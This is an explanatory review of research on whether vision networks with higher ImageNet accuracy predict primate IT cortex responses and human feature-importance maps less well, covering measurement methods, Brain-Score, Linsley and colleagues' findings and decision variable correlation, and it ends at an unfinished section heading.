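# Whether more accurate vision models become less humanlike in their representations

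## How the likeness of vision models to people is measured

Computer vision is the part of artificial intelligence that extracts information from images, such as the name of the object in a photograph. Since 2012 its leading programs have been deep neural networks, which neuroscientists also use as models of how people and monkeys see. For some years, the better a network recognised objects, the more its internal activity resembled that of the primate visual brain. Several research groups now report that this no longer holds for the most accurate networks. Others disagree, partly because there are several ways to measure the resemblance.

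### Networks, ImageNet and the visual brain

A deep neural network is a calculation arranged in layers, each containing many units. A unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer, applies a simple rule (such as replacing negative results with zero) and passes the result on. The network takes in an image's pixels and produces a score for every possible label. During training, a program gradually adjusts the weights over many example images so that the right label gets the highest score more often. The number a unit produces for an image is its activity, and the pattern of activity across the units is the network's representation of that image.

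ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. In its standard test, a network assigns each image to one of 1,000 categories, and ImageNet accuracy is the share of test images it labels correctly.

Three kinds of network come up often. Convolutional networks apply the same small filters at every position in the image, so units in early layers respond to small patches and units in later layers to larger areas. Vision transformers cut the image into patches and use an operation called attention, which lets any patch affect the processing of any other. Self-supervised networks may have either design but train without labels, for example by adjusting their weights until two altered copies of one picture produce similar activity.

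In primates, object recognition depends on a series of brain areas called the ventral visual stream. It begins with V1, where neurons respond to edges, and runs through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal (IT) cortex, where neurons carry information about what the object is. The layers of a convolutional network roughly follow the order of these areas. *STSBench*, a paper on a neighbouring visual pathway, summarises earlier work as showing that early layers predict responses in V1 and later layers predict those in V4 and IT. Recording from single neurons requires electrodes in the brain, so most of the neural data come from macaque monkeys.

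### The 2014 result and the hope it raised

The link between accuracy and likeness goes back to Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014), in *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*. They recorded from 168 sites in the IT cortex of two macaques while the animals looked at 5,760 images. Each image showed a computer-rendered object from one of eight categories, such as a face, a chair or a boat, at varying size, position and angle. The backgrounds were random, so they gave no clue to the object.

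The team then ran the same images through thousands of small convolutional networks. For each network, they measured how well it sorted the objects into categories and how well its activity predicted the IT recordings. Among 2,016 networks with randomly chosen settings, the two measures correlated at 0.55. Among 2,043 networks whose settings a search procedure had tuned for recognition, the correlation was 0.78, although the tuning used no neural data. The best of these networks predicted IT as well as the best networks tuned directly to predict IT.

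A larger, four-layer network built on the same principle matched human performance on the recognition tasks. It predicted 48.5 percent of the explainable variation in IT responses, nearly twice as much as the best earlier model. Across this wider set of models, Yamins and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87.

IT activity supports object recognition, so a model that reproduced IT perfectly would have to recognise objects well. It is less obvious why a model trained only to recognise objects should come to resemble IT. The usual explanation is that evolution shaped the ventral stream for recognition, training shapes networks for the same task, and layered systems have a limited number of good ways to do it. If that is right, neuroscientists can rely on engineers to produce better models of the brain as a by-product of improving object recognition. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) describe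 this hope similarly in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, but they argue that the correlation between accuracy and similarity to IT has now reversed among the most accurate networks.

The large samples in the 2014 study included only networks with one to three layers, and its controls showed that accuracy alone was not enough to predict activity in the inferior temporal (IT) cortex well. A hypothetical observer with perfect knowledge of the category labels predicted IT activity markedly less well than the four-layer network did, so something about the layered design also mattered.

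Four years later, *Brain-Score* (Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues, 2018) tested whether the link still held. ImageNet accuracy had risen from AlexNet's 58 percent in 2012 to 85 percent. The 2018 version of this public benchmark averaged three scores: how well a network predicted the responses of V4 neurons, how well it predicted those of IT neurons, and how closely its pattern of successes and errors in naming objects matched people's. This average correlated with accuracy at 0.92 among networks below 70 percent ImageNet accuracy, but there was no significant correlation among those above 70 percent.

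The figure of 0.92 is for the average of all three scores. For IT alone, across all the networks, Schrimpf and colleagues give 0.80 in their text and 0.72 in their plot. Among the 25 networks in their ranking, most of the differences in the average must come from behaviour, because the behavioural scores range from 0.18 to 0.39, while the IT scores range only from 0.54 to 0.61 and the V4 scores from 0.61 to 0.67. *How aligned are different alignment metrics?* (2024) found the same in a later version of the benchmark, where behaviour accounted for 95 percent of the variance in the overall score and neural predictivity for 33 percent.

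Networks' scores for IT already differed very little in 2018. A small network with 48 percent ImageNet accuracy scored 0.592, and PNASNet, the most accurate network in the comparison at 82.9 percent, scored 0.590.

In *Integrative Benchmarking to Advance Neurally Mechanistic Models of Human Intelligence*, Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues (2020) proposed that Brain-Score could do for brain models what ImageNet had done for computer vision, by giving modellers a public score to compete on. They weighted all the benchmarks equally because any other choice seemed arbitrary to them. They also assumed that the ventral streams of humans and macaques are nearly identical. Much of this literature rests on that assumption, because the neural scores used to call a network "humanlike" measure its resemblance to a few monkeys.

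### Neural predictivity and the noise ceiling

Accuracy cannot measure likeness, because two systems can reach the same answers in different ways. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, trained a network to tell closed outlines from open ones. It got 99.95 percent right, compared with 88 percent for people. When they changed the colour of the lines, the network's accuracy fell almost to chance on some versions, while people did as well with white lines as with black ones.

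Researchers therefore compare the internal activity of models and brains, most often by measuring neural predictivity. Schrimpf and colleagues used the version described below.

1. Monkeys see a set of images, each about 50 times, and electrodes record how strongly each neuron fires. The average over the repeats is the neuron's response to that image.
2. The same images go through the network, and the experimenter reads off the activity of one layer.
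3. The images fall into two groups. On the training group, a regression finds the weighted sum of network units that best reproduces each neuron's responses: y = Xw + ε, where y stands for the neuron's responses, X for the network's activity, w for the fitted weights and ε for noise.
4. With the weights now fixed, the network's activity on the remaining images yields predicted responses. The correlation between predicted and measured responses is the neuron's score.
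5. The median over all neurons, averaged over several ways of splitting the images, is the layer's score. The best layer stands for the network.

No model can reach a correlation of 1, because a neuron responds somewhat differently each time the same image appears. The noise ceiling is an estimate of the best score any model could reach on such noisy data. Experimenters calculate it by splitting the repeated responses to each image into two halves, correlating the halves, and correcting for the fact that each contains only half the data. For the IT recordings in Brain-Score, the ceiling was 0.817.

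The best IT score of 2018, from a network called DenseNet-169, was 0.606. Dividing this by the ceiling of 0.817 gives 0.74, or about three quarters of the attainable correlation. Many studies then square the result to turn the correlation into a share of variance, which gives 0.55. The same network can therefore score 0.61, 0.74 or 0.55 on the same neurons, depending on which calculation is used.

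In Brain-Score's documentation, *Benchmarks* defines a score of 1 as a match at ceiling level. Brain-Score's sample output shows a raw correlation of 0.225, a ceiling of 0.816 and a final score of 0.076, which is (0.225 / 0.816) squared. Anyone comparing scores across papers has to check how each paper calculates them.

The ceiling of 0.817 reflects how consistent each neuron's own responses are, and the neurons come from two monkeys. Schrimpf and colleagues point out that one model can hardly match the quirks of every monkey, so the true limit may be lower. They could not tell whether the networks had stopped improving or the data could no longer show improvement.

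### Representational similarity analysis

Representational similarity analysis compares which images each system treats as alike, so unlike regression, it doesn't have to match units to neurons. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) describes the procedure. For every pair of images, researchers compute how different the two patterns of activity are, commonly as 1 minus their correlation. They put the results in a square table with a row and a column for each image. They make one table for the brain and another for the network, and the likeness score is the correlation between the two tables.

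In *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation*, for instance, 96 images gave a 96-by-96 table of distances, with 4,560 distinct pairs. Nili and colleagues recommend correlating the ranks of the entries instead of their values, since brain scanners may stretch or squeeze the distances between patterns. The result then depends only on whether pairs that are farther apart in the brain are also farther apart in the network.

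*Representational geometry* explains that the method is convenient because researchers don't have to match each model unit to a neuron or a spot in a brain scan. A related measure, mutual nearest neighbours, considers only the images closest to each image and is used mostly in work on whether models converge.

The two methods can lead to different conclusions about the same network. Yamins and colleagues applied both to their four-layer network. Its predictions accounted for about half of the explainable variation in the responses of single IT neurons. When they compared the table of dissimilarities computed from its predictions for the whole IT population with the table from the recorded responses, the match was close to the noise ceiling. They suggested that much of what the network missed in single neurons may not matter for recognising objects. The second test could equally be easier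 to pass.

### Feature importance maps

A person may recognise a bird by its beak while a network recognises it by the branch it sits on. Feature importance maps are meant to reveal such differences. Linsley and colleagues collected the human maps with ClickMe, an online game in which players teach a computer "student" by highlighting the parts of a picture most useful for recognising the object. Different players produced very similar maps.

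To make the network's map, researchers compute how much the network's decision would change if each pixel were changed slightly on its own (the gradient of the decision with respect to that pixel), then smooth the result. Human feature agreement is the correlation between this map and the human one, computed separately for each image. It measures what drives the network's decision, so two networks could score differently even if they group images in much the same way.

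### Odd-one-out choices

The last measure requires no brain recordings or maps. A person sees three images and picks the one least like the others. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations*, compared networks with 1.46 million such choices from 5,301 people, on pictures of 1,854 kinds of object. They measured the similarity of each pair of images by the cosine of the angle between the network's two activity patterns, which is the sum of the patterns' unit-by-unit products divided by the product of their lengths. The network's odd one out is the image left over from the most similar pair. Odd-one-out accuracy is the share of triplets in which the person picked that same image.

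Take an imaginary layer with three units and pictures of a strawberry, a banana and a fire engine. Suppose the activities are these:

| Image | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strawberry | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Fire engine | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Banana | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Each pattern has length 3 (for the strawberry, the square root of 4 + 4 + 1). The similarities are then:

- strawberry and fire engine: (4 + 2 + 2) / 9 = 0.89
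- strawberry and banana: (0 + 6 + 0) / 9 = 0.67
- fire engine and banana: (0 + 3 + 0) / 9 = 0.33

The network represents the strawberry and the fire engine as the closest pair, so its odd one out is the banana. Most people would presumably pick the fire engine because the other two are fruit, so the triplet counts as a miss.

If unit 1 responds to the colour red and we leave it out, the similarity of strawberry and banana becomes 0.89, that of strawberry and fire engine becomes 0.80, and the fire engine is the odd one out. The network already represented the distinction people make, but it weighted colour too heavily for that distinction to determine the choice. Muttenthaler and colleagues therefore also report a second score. They fit a linear reweighting of the network's activity to human choices and test it on new images, which raised the agreement substantially. A low score without this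 fitting does not show that the network lacks the distinctions people make.

Guessing gives 33.3 percent on this task. The best possible score is 67.2 percent, because people disagree with each other about triplets such as knife, table and candelabra. A network that agrees with people half the time is therefore about halfway between guessing and the best possible score.

### What "less humanlike" can mean

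The claim that models become "less humanlike" as their ImageNet accuracy rises can mean at least three things. The simplest is that such scores fall, so that more accurate networks predict IT worse than less accurate ones do, or agree less with people's maps and choices.

A score that stays flat as accuracy rises is a weaker finding than one that falls. Muttenthaler and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.099) between ImageNet accuracy and odd-one-out accuracy when nothing was fitted to the human judgments. By this measure, more accurate networks have not become less humanlike. But the result also goes against the hope of 2014, because better engineering no longer produces a better model of human vision.

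A network can also keep everything it shares with the brain while adding a growing part that has no human counterpart. Neural predictivity, which uses regression to predict neural responses from the network's units, can fail to detect this addition. If a network gains a thousand units that correspond to nothing in IT, the regression can assign them weights near zero, leaving the score unchanged. Representational similarity analysis is more sensitive to the extra units because every unit affects the distances between images. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) therefore distinguishes symmetric measures from directional ones. Detecting the extra units by regression requires predicting the network's units from the neurons and measuring how much remains unexplained.

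## The case that the most accurate models predict visual cortex less well

Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023) argue in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* that networks have become steadily worse at predicting activity in the inferotemporal (IT) cortex as their ImageNet accuracy has improved.

### The trend on Brain-Score

Brain-Score publishes how well networks predict three sets of recordings from inferior temporal (IT) cortex, taken from experiments that used different images. Linsley and colleagues first plotted these public scores against ImageNet accuracy for 104 networks. On all three datasets, the best neural scores fell as accuracy rose.

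The claim concerns the accuracy frontier, the line through the models with the best likeness score at each level of accuracy. A model may predict IT badly only because it was poorly trained, so it makes sense to look at the best models rather than the average one. The frontier shows the closest match available at a given accuracy, but a few models determine where it runs.

Linsley and colleagues also call this line a Pareto front. Strictly, a Pareto front contains only the networks that no other network beats on both accuracy and neural score. It therefore slopes downwards whatever the data, so its direction proves little and the size of the fall matters more. The team report no slope or correlation coefficient for it in their text.

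### Recordings that map responses within an image

A standard recording gives one number per neuron for each image, which cannot show what part of the image the neuron responded to. To find out what the networks were getting wrong, the team used recordings that Arcaro, Ponce and Livingstone had made for *The neurons that mistook a hat for a face* (2020).

1. The experimenters implanted arrays of 32 electrodes in IT, two in Monkey 1 and one in Monkey 2. For each array they located the receptive field, the small part of the view (1 to 3 degrees across) in which a stimulus makes the neurons fire.
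2. The monkey kept its eyes on a red dot while a picture 16 degrees wide appeared on the screen.
3. From one presentation to the next, the picture moved to another position on a grid, so that a different part of it fell on the receptive field.
4. The average firing at each position, laid out on the grid, forms a map of the parts of the picture that drive the neurons.

Arcaro and colleagues used a 17 by 17 grid of positions for Monkey 1 and a 9 by 9 grid for Monkey 2. Linsley and colleagues, who analyzed a different set of 14 pictures for each monkey, describe smaller grids. But their totals of 4,046 and 1,134 image patches are exactly 14 times the number of positions in Arcaro and colleagues' grids.

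To score a network, they cut a layer's activity for each image into patches that matched the grid. They fitted the usual regression on all but one image and used it to predict the firing across the remaining one. The score is the rank correlation between the predicted and measured maps, divided by the noise ceiling. It measures how well a network predicts differences between places within one image, whereas the usual Brain-Score test measures how well it predicts differences between images.

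A network that excels on ordinary photographs might do badly on Brain-Score's rendered objects simply because they look artificial. The pictures from the new recordings avoid this problem. Linsley and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell each set of pictures from ImageNet photographs, using a network's activity as input. The classifier identified the standard Brain-Score images 98.7 percent of the time, but its accuracy on the new pictures was only 56.5 percent, which was not significantly better than guessing.

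Linsley and colleagues then tested 135 networks: 62 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, 23 networks trained on additional data, 25 vision transformers, 10 self-supervised networks and 15 networks trained to be robust. The last group included networks given adversarial training, which uses images with tiny alterations designed to mislead the network. In all three arrays, the team found the same trade-off between ImageNet accuracy and neural predictivity as on Brain-Score, and they also found it in other time windows after the picture came on. Self-supervision and adversarial training, which other researchers had proposed as ways to make networks more brain-like, made no difference.

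To illustrate the decline, they compare two networks. ConvNeXt-tiny has an ImageNet accuracy of 74.3 percent in their list and ResNetv2-152x4 has 84.9 percent, yet the two predict the neurons equally well. Ten points of accuracy brought no gain in neural predictivity, but this doesn't show a decline, because we would see the same result if predictivity had levelled off.

### Faces in the neurons, background in the networks

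The maps also suggested a reason for the poor predictions. The neurons responded most to faces, some other objects and things that usually accompany faces. But in Linsley and colleagues' maps, ResNetv2-152x4 predicted strong activity in the background of the pictures, as did a self-supervised ResNet-18 and an adversarially trained ResNetv2-50.

They examined ResNet-50 more closely with a technique that breaks its predictions down into a few recurring visual features. For the posterior array in Monkey 1, the features that contributed most were background, oriented edges and a mixture of heads, bodies, arms and hands. They compared this with a ResNet-50 trained with the neural harmonizer, which pushes a network to use the image regions people consider important. That version relied mostly on parts of faces, heads and arms, and it predicted the neurons better.

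With so few pictures, a regression can easily rely on background that happens to accompany faces. But the team fitted the harmonized networks to the same pictures, and those networks did better, so the small sample can't be the whole explanation.

The choice of neurons is a more serious problem. Arcaro and colleagues placed their arrays in face patches, regions of IT where neurons respond more to faces than to other things. They measured this preference as the difference between the responses to faces and to other images, divided by their sum. In the middle lateral patch, the index was 0.63 in one monkey and 0.64 in the other, which corresponds to a response about four and a half times as strong to faces as to other images. In the posterior patch of Monkey 1, it was 0.24, or about 1.6 times as strong.

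ImageNet has no category for faces or people, although many of its photographs contain them. A network can therefore become more accurate on ImageNet without getting better at anything these neurons do.

Linsley and colleagues acknowledge that this could bias their results in ways that are hard to predict. They answer that the neurons also responded to things other than faces, and that the same trade-off appears in Brain-Score's recordings from neurons selective for objects. The second point is stronger, because much of what looked like a response to other things was still about faces. Arcaro and colleagues found that neurons in the middle lateral patch responded to the spot where a face ought to be, for example to a paper bag over someone's head. The same object activated the neurons only when it was above a body. To predict this, a network must represent, at the location of the bag, that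 there is a body below, which few networks trained to name objects would need to do.

The 95 neurons also came from only three arrays, and Arcaro and colleagues found the responses within each array so uniform that they pooled them for their own analyses. As evidence about IT in general, the recordings are therefore closer to three samples than to 95.

The noise ceiling is also unusual. Linsley and colleagues set each neuron's ceiling for a picture at its highest correlation with any other neuron for that picture. They say they did this because the pictures did not repeat at the same position, although Arcaro and colleagues describe several presentations at each position. A neighbouring neuron may share some of the noise, which would make the ceiling too high, or respond to slightly different things, which would make it too low. The same ceiling applies to every network, though, so it affects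 the level of the scores much more than the ranking.

### A rise to 70 percent and a fall after it

Linsley and colleagues (2025) report that networks predicted responses in inferior temporal (IT) cortex better as their ImageNet accuracy rose to about 70 percent, but that the best scores fell as accuracy rose further. The comparison used Brain-Score's version of the recordings that Yamins and colleagues had used in 2014. At about 70 percent accuracy, the best networks explained roughly half of the neural variance.

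Using the same neurons and pictures as in 2014 strengthens the comparison, because if the correlation has changed sign, the newer networks must be the cause. The turning point also agrees with what Schrimpf and colleagues found in 2018, that accuracy above 70 percent no longer predicted the overall Brain-Score.

Statisticians call the turning point a changepoint, meaning the place in an ordered series where one trend gives way to another. Here the series is the networks on the accuracy frontier, ordered by accuracy. The line through them rises up to the changepoint and then falls. In the Brain-Score data, the changepoint was at VOneGRCNN-52e-full, a convolutional network with recurrent connections, which feed a layer's activity back into the calculation.

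Anyone can submit a network to Brain-Score under a pseudonym, so it is often unclear how its makers trained it. Linsley and colleagues therefore ran a second test with networks from TIMM, a public library that implements a decade of vision models in a standard way. All had their final training on ImageNet. The researchers again used neural maps from Arcaro's experiment, this time from posterior IT.

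The researchers measured accuracy on a version of ImageNet that accepts more than one correct label when a picture contains several objects. Other researchers had spent a year measuring how well five people do on it, so the networks could be compared directly with humans. Of the networks tested, 111 (30 percent) scored within the human range and four (1 percent) scored above it. All four belong to the EVA family of large vision transformers.

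These highly accurate networks predicted IT poorly. EVA-02, from 2023, matched the neurons no better than MobileNetV3, a small network from 2019 built to run on phones. The changepoint in this set was TResNet, a variant of ResNet that runs faster on graphics processors. Linsley and colleagues found similar reversals when they measured accuracy on the original ImageNet or on harder versions of it.

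EVA-02 and MobileNetV3 also tied. Their similar scores fit a rise and fall, with the two networks on opposite sides of the peak, but they fit a flat line just as well. The evidence for a fall is that networks near TResNet scored higher than EVA-02, and that evidence depends on how precisely the recordings can rank networks. Only Monkey 1 had an array in the posterior patch. If the 2025 analysis used the same recordings as the 2023 analysis, its ranking of about 370 networks is based on 31 neurons in one animal and 14 pictures.

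Linsley and colleagues then looked for features of the networks that might explain the change. They divided the networks into those less accurate than TResNet and those more accurate. Within each group they ran an analysis of variance, which estimates how much of the difference in a score goes with each of several factors. The factors included:

- whether the network was convolutional or a transformer
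- its number of layers and parameters (the adjustable weights)
- the size of the images it takes in
- whether it had trained on ImageNet alone, on a larger set of images, or on images paired with text
- its ImageNet accuracy

In the less accurate group, networks with higher accuracy and more training data predicted IT better, as earlier studies had found. In the more accurate group, no design choice explained why some networks predicted IT better than others. Linsley and colleagues conclude that the strategies behind superhuman accuracy are unrelated to those that govern primate vision.

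This goes further than the analysis allows. A factor can matter without reaching significance when the scores are noisy or the networks in the group are much alike. The list also covers only the choices that engineers commonly vary. It omits harmonized training, which raised neural predictivity in the team's own experiments. A more cautious reading is that, among the most accurate networks, the usual ways of improving a network no longer clearly affect how well it predicts these neurons.

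### Decision variable correlation

All the results so far depend on regressions from network units to neurons. In *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025), Qian, Geisler and Wei reported a decline with a measure that does not fit networks to neurons.

Decision variable correlation comes from signal detection theory, which treats a choice between two options as a comparison of a single number, the decision variable, with a threshold. Suppose two people sort photographs into cars and boats without mistakes. One may find a certain amphibious vehicle barely carlike, while the other sees it as an ordinary car. They give the same answer, but their decision variables for that picture differ. Decision variable correlation measures how much two observers agree about these finer differences. An observer can be a person, a monkey's visual cortex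 or a network.

Qian and colleagues used the familiar recordings with 3,200 pictures of objects from eight categories, 400 per category. The recordings cover about 100 neurons per monkey, V4 and IT combined. From each network, they used the penultimate layer, the one just before the label scores. The calculation has five steps.

1. Take two categories, such as cars and boats, and collect each observer's activity for all their pictures.
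2. Divide each observer's neurons or units at random into two halves. Compress each half to 25 numbers per picture, along the directions in which its activity varies most.
3. In each half, find the axis that best separates the two categories. The position of a picture along this axis is its decision variable.
4. Correlate the decision variables of the two observers across the pictures of one category at a time. Otherwise the correlation would be high for any two observers that can tell cars from boats.
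5. Correct for noise, repeat for every pair of categories and average the results. Eight categories form 28 pairs, so there are 56 values to average.

The correction in the last step is

corrected correlation = r_cross / r_self

Here r_cross is the geometric mean of the four possible correlations between a half of observer A and a half of observer B. r_self measures how well each observer's own halves agree, and is the geometric mean of A's half-to-half correlation and B's. If r_cross is 0.20 and the half-to-half correlations are 0.50 for A and 0.80 for B, then r_self is the square root of 0.50 × 0.80, or 0.63, and the corrected value is 0.20 / 0.63 = 0.32. Without the correction, noisy neurons would make any two observers look less alike than they are.

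The main results were these:

| Comparison | Decision variable correlation |
|---|---|
| Monkey and monkey, V4 and IT together | 0.57 |
| Monkey and monkey, V4 only | 0.63 |
| Monkey and monkey, IT only | 0.41 |
| Monkeys and 43 networks trained on ImageNet alone | 0.29 |
| Monkeys and 9 adversarially trained networks | 0.27 |
| Monkeys and 13 networks trained on larger datasets | 0.24 |

The networks were about half as similar to the monkeys as the monkeys were to each other. Among the 43 networks trained on ImageNet alone, whose accuracy ranged from 57 to 85 percent, the correlation between accuracy and similarity to the monkeys was -0.70. This correlation is the clearest quantitative evidence for a decline, and unlike the frontier, it includes every network in the sample.

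The result held when Qian and colleagues varied the method. The figure stayed between -0.70 and -0.76 when they used 10 or 50 compressed dimensions instead of 25, rank correlations, or a different way of finding the axis. In recordings of 168 neurons from another monkey, it was -0.84 for a smaller selection of networks. Representational similarity analysis of the average patterns for the categories gave -0.66.

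Qian and colleagues' list of networks also casts doubt on the example that Linsley's team chose in 2023. It gives ConvNeXt-tiny an ImageNet accuracy of 82.5 percent, not 74.3, and ResNetv2-152x4 an accuracy of 84.3 percent. Different trained versions of a network can differ in accuracy, but with the versions Qian's team used, the tie would be between two networks less than two points apart, which would be almost no evidence of a trend.

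Qian and colleagues examined two remedies, larger training sets and adversarial training, and neither brought networks closer to the monkeys. The networks with larger training sets, including one trained on images paired with text, had the lowest average similarity to the monkeys. Most of them are very accurate, at 80 to 88 percent, so their low scores may reflect the general trend of similarity falling as accuracy rises, rather than harm from the extra data. The result for adversarial training is more telling because those networks are less accurate, at 53 to 79 percent. The trend alone would suggest that they resemble the monkeys more than average, but they resembled them slightly less, though they resembled one another closely, at 0.69.

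The finding about larger datasets seems to contradict earlier behavioural studies, in which networks with more training data made errors more like people's. Those studies used Cohen's kappa, which measures how often two observers are right and wrong on the same pictures, beyond what chance would produce. Qian and colleagues show that kappa has an upper limit that depends on the difference d between the two observers' accuracies:

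kappa ≤ (1 − d)² / (1 + d²)

If people get 90 percent right and a network gets 50 percent, the difference in accuracy, d, is 0.4, and kappa cannot exceed 0.36 / 1.16 = 0.31, however similar their vision is. If a better-trained network reaches 80 percent, the limit rises to 0.80. Part of the apparent gain in similarity could therefore come from accuracy alone. In a reanalysis of human responses to pictures reduced to edges, kappa was low wherever the accuracies were far apart.

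Some features of the study, such as its use of the penultimate layer, could exaggerate the decline. Brain-Score instead uses whichever layer fits the neurons best, which in a very deep network may be well before the end. If the last layers of accurate networks have become more specialised for ImageNet's 1,000 labels, decision variable correlation would fall even if an earlier layer still matched the brain.

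Simple properties of the images may also contribute to the fall in similarity. Qian and colleagues separated pairs of categories with 70 percent accuracy using only raw pixel values, which had decision variable correlations of 0.15 and 0.20 with the two monkeys. The rendered objects evidently have such distinctive outlines that part of the task needs little visual processing. A weaker network that retains more of this pixel information could resemble the monkeys somewhat more for reasons unrelated to recognising objects. Qian and colleagues suggest repeating the test with more complex and varied images. The main analysis also pools V4 with IT, so it cannot show which area accounts for the fall.

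### A challenge from the Brain-Score group

The decline does not appear in every large comparison. In *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026) tested more than 600 networks on eight sets of recordings from monkeys and people. Both the 2014 correlation and the -0.70 that Qian's team found came from one of these sets. Averaged over datasets and brain areas, more accurate networks predicted neural responses better, with smaller gains but no decline among the most accurate networks.

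The two findings are partly compatible. Gokce and colleagues included networks trained on as few as 565 images, so much of their range lies where everyone agrees that scores rise. Their average also includes early visual areas and human brain scans, which could hide a decline limited to IT. The decline is harder to reconcile with their results for 12 larger networks, some trained on as many as 2.2 billion images. If scale makes models worse, these networks should fall below the others. In the plots of neural predictivity against computing power and training data, they instead continued along the levelling curve fitted to the smaller networks.

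## The case that accurate models rely on different image features than people do

Predictions of neural activity rest on recordings from a few monkeys. Other researchers have looked for the decline in behaviour, where they can test people directly. One group compared which parts of a picture people and networks rely on. Others tested whether people and networks pick the same distorted copy of a picture as closest to the original.

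### How people mark the parts that matter

The human feature importance maps come from two online games. Linsley, Eberhardt and colleagues (2017) introduced the older one, Clicktionary, in *What are the visual features underlying human versus machine vision?* One player, the "teacher", sees a photograph, and the other, the "student", sees a blank canvas. As the teacher drags the mouse over the photograph, small squares of it appear on the student's canvas until the student types the name of the object. Each new square has to lie close to the previous one, so teachers can't scatter squares across the picture. The importance of a pixel is the number of squares that covered it, averaged over all pairs of players.

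The maps from two random halves of the players correlated at 0.88 in an experiment with 46 people and at 0.79 in one with 14.

Clicktionary covered only a few hundred images, because it needed two players online at the same time. For ClickMe, described in *Learning what and where to attend* (Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues, 2018), the team replaced the student with a network. A player has seven seconds to reveal enough of the picture for the network to recognise the object, and earns more points for succeeding faster. The 1,235 players produced 472,946 maps of 196,499 ImageNet images. They nearly always marked the face on animals, even snakes, and favoured the front, cockpit or wheels on vehicles.

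Players might have learned to mark what helps the network instead of what matters to people. But Linsley and colleagues report that the 200 most frequent players did no better in the second half of their rounds than in the first (53.61 against 53.64 percent). The maps from ClickMe and Clicktionary also correlated at 0.59 on ten images used in both games.

The team then tested whether the marked regions are enough for recognition. They briefly showed 120 people partly hidden pictures and asked whether each contained an animal. People who saw the regions marked in ClickMe reached their best accuracy with only 6 percent of the pixels visible. People who saw the regions that attract attention during free viewing needed the whole picture to reach that accuracy. The marked features are enough for recognition, although people may also use others when they see a whole picture.

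### Agreement in 84 networks

In *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022) used both sets of maps and were the first to report a decline in human feature agreement. They tested 84 networks, including convolutional networks, vision transformers, self-supervised networks and networks trained to be robust. For each image, they computed the rank correlation between the network's gradient map and the average human map. They divided the mean correlation by 0.66, the agreement between random halves of the players, so a network would score 100 percent if it agreed with people as much as the two halves agreed with each other.

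No network came close, and the best, DenseNet121, scored 38 percent, a raw correlation of about 0.25. Agreement got worse among networks more accurate than DenseNet121. ConvNeXt had the highest ImageNet accuracy in the study, 85.8 percent, but its agreement score was 22 percent. BagNet33, which classifies pictures from small patches without regard to their arrangement, had the same score with 63 percent accuracy. The Clicktionary maps showed a similar trade-off.

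The evidence that agreement with people falls as accuracy rises is the drop from 38 to 22 percent along the accuracy frontier. The tie between ConvNeXt and BagNet33 does not show a fall, and Fel and colleagues do not report a correlation between accuracy and agreement across all 84 networks.

One of their controls makes the scores harder to interpret. They averaged the ClickMe maps into a single map, which is brightest in the middle, and compared it with the individual maps. Only 42 of the 84 networks scored higher than this fixed map, which contains no information about the particular picture. Linsley and colleagues had already found that two players' maps correlate at 0.18 for different pictures, which is 31 percent of the 0.58 correlation for the same picture. The two studies processed the maps differently, so the percentages are not strictly comparable, but 31 percent is well within the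 range of the networks' scores.

A network could therefore agree less with people either because it relies on the background or because its gradients are spread more evenly over the picture. Fel and colleagues suggest that the bias towards the centre comes from where objects sit in ImageNet photographs, not from a habit of the players. They are probably right, but that doesn't show which explanation is correct. To find out, they would have to remove the average map from both the players' maps and the network's before computing the correlation.

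### Recognising animals from fragments

Two observers can look at the same part of a picture but use it differently, so Fel and colleagues ran another experiment that requires no gradient maps from the networks.

1. They took 200 Clicktionary images, half of animals and half of vehicles, and turned them grey.
2. They hid each picture behind scrambled noise, except for a connected region around the pixel that players had found most important. The region contained between 1 and 100 percent of the important pixels.
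3. They gave 199 people 550 milliseconds to see each picture and decide whether it showed an animal.
4. They showed the networks the same pictures. If the network's top label out of 1,000 was any kind of animal, they counted the answer as "animal".
5. For people and for each network, they plotted accuracy against the amount visible, after adjusting for differences in overall performance, and compared the curves.

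More accurate networks again resembled people less. For example, a standard vision transformer needed to see more of the important region than people did before its accuracy rose.

The network closest to people was BagNet33, which had reached only 22 percent on the ClickMe maps. The mismatch extended to other networks. Among those with ordinary training, scores on the ClickMe maps correlated at 0.77 with scores on the Clicktionary maps, but only at 0.51 with scores in the animal experiment. The correlation between the Clicktionary maps and the animal experiment, which used the same pictures, was 0.21 and not significant. The experiment is valuable because it shows a trade-off with a separate method. But even when the same parts of an image matter to a network and to people, the network may use them differently, so "humanlike strategy" does not seem to be a single property.

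The networks had also never trained on grey fragments surrounded by noise. The noise may have worsened some networks' performance, and BagNet33 may have done better because it processes each patch separately.

### The peak moves to a robust network

Linsley and colleagues repeated the comparison of maps in 2025 with networks from the TIMM library, this time smoothing the gradients. A ResNet50 with extra-wide layers and adversarial training had the highest agreement, at about 50 percent. Among less accurate networks, agreement depended on training data and training method, but the team no longer found these relationships among more accurate networks, where agreement fell steeply.

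They attribute the fall to ImageNet, on which a network can gain accuracy from background textures, overall image statistics or even watermarks, which people ignore when they name an object. In their example pictures, a standard vision transformer relied on watermarks and backgrounds, while people marked parts of the object. Fel and colleagues had suggested in 2022 that some recent gains in accuracy come from such shortcuts. They also pointed out that many ImageNet labels are wrong, which makes it unclear what accuracy beyond the human level means.

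### Do gradient maps show what a network uses?

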